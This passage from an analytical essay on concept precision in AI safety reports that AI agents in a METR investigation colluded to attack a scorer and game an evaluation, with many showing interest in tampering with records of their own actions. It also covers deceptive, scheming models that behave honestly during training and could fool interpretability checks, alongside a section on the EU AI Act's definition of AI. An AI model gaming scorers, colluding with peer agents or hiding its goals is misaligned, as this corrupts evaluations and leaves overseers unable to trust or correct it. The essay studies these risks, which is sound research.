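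The circumstances supported the same conclusion. Many agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, so a stolen solution would have been of little use to them. The group had also worked out how to produce the codes that counted as answers, but believed the scorer would fail anyone who got a code by cheating. It had already spent days on other ways to fool the scorer. An aim that explains all of this is better supported than one that explains only the break-in.

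The group's aims sometimes differed from those of its members. METR reports that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they believed it would be useful to the others and were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent judged the activity malicious and did not take part.

METR has good reason to word its conclusion cautiously. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These copies often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and METR can't rule out that they deliberately misled it. One reader, commenting on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, objected that this method would fail catastrophically if the models were scheming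 together. The investigators also had no access to the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, so they couldn't, for example, give it solvable tasks to see whether it still went after the scorer, which would have been the equivalent of swapping the arms of the mouse's maze.

A vague concept did affect one of METR's figures. Using a classifier, METR found that at least 20 per cent of the agents clearly expressed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. Some earlier estimates, which used looser criteria, were about 50 per cent. Anyone comparing this incident with a later one will need to know which criteria each investigation used.

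The conclusion about motive doesn't need that much precision, because it mainly helps developers choose a remedy. If the agents were after solutions, developers should guard the solutions better. If they were after the scorer, guarding the solutions would achieve little, and removing the impossible tasks, which the test's makers estimate at 30 to 40 per cent of the total, would help more. The investigators could tell these motives apart without defining "motive", much as a detective can tell a murder for money from a murder for revenge. They still can't say how the agents came to have such aims, because the agreement with OpenAI left the agents' training out of the investigation.

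### Deciding what a law covers

A regulator can't give a vague answer when a company asks whether it has to obey a law. The European Union's AI Act applies to "AI systems", which it defines as machine-based systems that work with varying levels of autonomy and, for "explicit or implicit objectives", infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition has been in force since February 2025.

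The word "objectives" excludes very little, because objectives may be implicit and nearly every program has a purpose. Autonomy also excludes little, since its level may vary. Whether a system counts as AI therefore depends mostly on whether it infers how to produce its output. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how to apply the definition. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines defining Artificial Intelligence systems*, the guidelines cover machine learning and systems based on logic and stored knowledge, but exclude basic data processing, classical heuristic systems and simple prediction systems.

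A program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's would presumably be a simple prediction system, while a neural network trained on decades of weather records would be an AI system. A traditional chess program with hand-written scoring rules looks like a classical heuristic system. If so, the Act leaves out the clearest example of an optimizer under the internal-search definition. This omission would be a serious flaw in a theory of agency, but it does little harm in a law meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

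Some systems will fall in between, such as a forecasting program that adjusts a few weights each week. The law firm CMS notes in *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems* that the guidelines can't list every case, so someone has to assess each system on its own characteristics. The guidelines aren't binding. SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* adds that the Commission means to update them as new questions arise, and the courts have the last word on what the Act means. The definition has no sharp boundary, but there is a procedure for deciding individual cases.

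According to Stevens & Bolton's *Defining AI* (2025), a system outside the definition is not directly subject to the Act. Because the definition is vague, a company with a borderline product may not know whether it has any duties, and regulators in two countries might tell it different things. But the Act also sorts the systems that meet the definition by risk and reserves its strictest rules for the dangerous uses. Including a harmless program by mistake should therefore burden its maker little, while excluding a harmful one could do serious harm to other people, so it makes sense to err on the broad side. An exact rule would also be easier to evade. If the law covered only networks above a certain size, a company could build one just below it.

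### Defining a danger away

In all these cases, someone chose a concept that people could apply, but such a concept may leave out what worried them in the first place. Shah and colleagues themselves describe the most worrying case, a model that is scheming in Carlsmith's sense. It behaves exactly as an honest model would throughout training, so a definition based on behaviour can't distinguish the two until the deceptive one acts. Langosco and colleagues add that a mesa-optimizer might deceive people or seek power in the same conditions it trained in, which their term doesn't cover because it concerns only new environments. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still treats mesa-optimization as a separate danger, which "may conceal itself by design".

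This could mislead people. A company might run a thousand tests, find no goal misgeneralization, and announce that its model has no bad goals. The Viking scientists made the same mistake when they treated an instrument for detecting organic matter as a test for life.

Shah and colleagues can answer part of this. Their definition covers the deceptive model, though only once it acts on its goal. In that respect it is narrower than "mesa-optimizer", but it is broader in also covering harmful networks that never search. They also argue that deception gives researchers something extra to look for, because a deceptive model must in some sense know that people wouldn't approve of its plans, whereas the CoinRun program did not know that anyone wanted the coin. Researchers might find that knowledge by examining the model's internal workings, although Shah and colleagues concede that a model could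 learn to deceive researchers who use these methods as well.

Researchers can also keep both concepts. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, a forum post by Hubinger, reserves "inner alignment" for models that search internally, and uses "objective robustness" for the broader question of whether a model's objective carries over to new situations. But Cappelen's doubts about controlling words seem justified here. Two years later, Shah and colleagues used "inner misalignment" for any mismatch between the objective a model was trained on and the one its behaviour reveals, the broad usage Hubinger had tried to stop. When one term covers both meanings, researchers can easily test for the broad failure and claim to have ruled out the hidden one. They can therefore best answer the objection by stating, with each test, which dangers it could not have detected.

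### How much precision each task needs

| Task | Sharp boundary | Observer independence | Uniqueness | Predictive exactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving that an agent won't resist shutdown | Yes, for every term in the theorem | Yes, including for what counts as being off | No, one suitable definition is enough | Yes, in situations that nobody has tested |
| Finding a planted objective | No | Yes, but knowing what was planted provides most of it | No | Some, since the right answer should predict new behaviour |
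| Explaining an incident | No | Yes, in that another team with the same records should find the same motive | No | Enough to choose a remedy |
| Deciding what a law covers | Only when a case requires it | Yes, since regulators should agree | No | No |

None of the tasks needs a single definition that everyone uses. Thornley can prove his result about one definition of shutdown while other researchers work with another, and a country outside the European Union can define AI systems differently. But people have to say which definition they used, as METR's two figures for tampering show.

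All four tasks need some observer independence, but they get it in different ways. A theorem fixes its terms in advance, the people judging the audit already know the answer, and the law relies on courts. METR's investigation had the least support for it, because outsiders can't read most of the transcripts or question the main model.

The tasks differ most in how exactly they require behaviour to be predicted. The Act can work without exact predictions, and METR's explanation only has to be good enough to show what to repair. A shutdown proof has to predict a network's behaviour correctly, even in conditions very unlike its training. An auditor who wanted to declare an ordinary model free of hidden goals would need the same exactness, but would have no planted goal to check her answer against. If she found nothing, she would not know whether the model had no hidden goals or she had looked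 for the wrong sort of thing.
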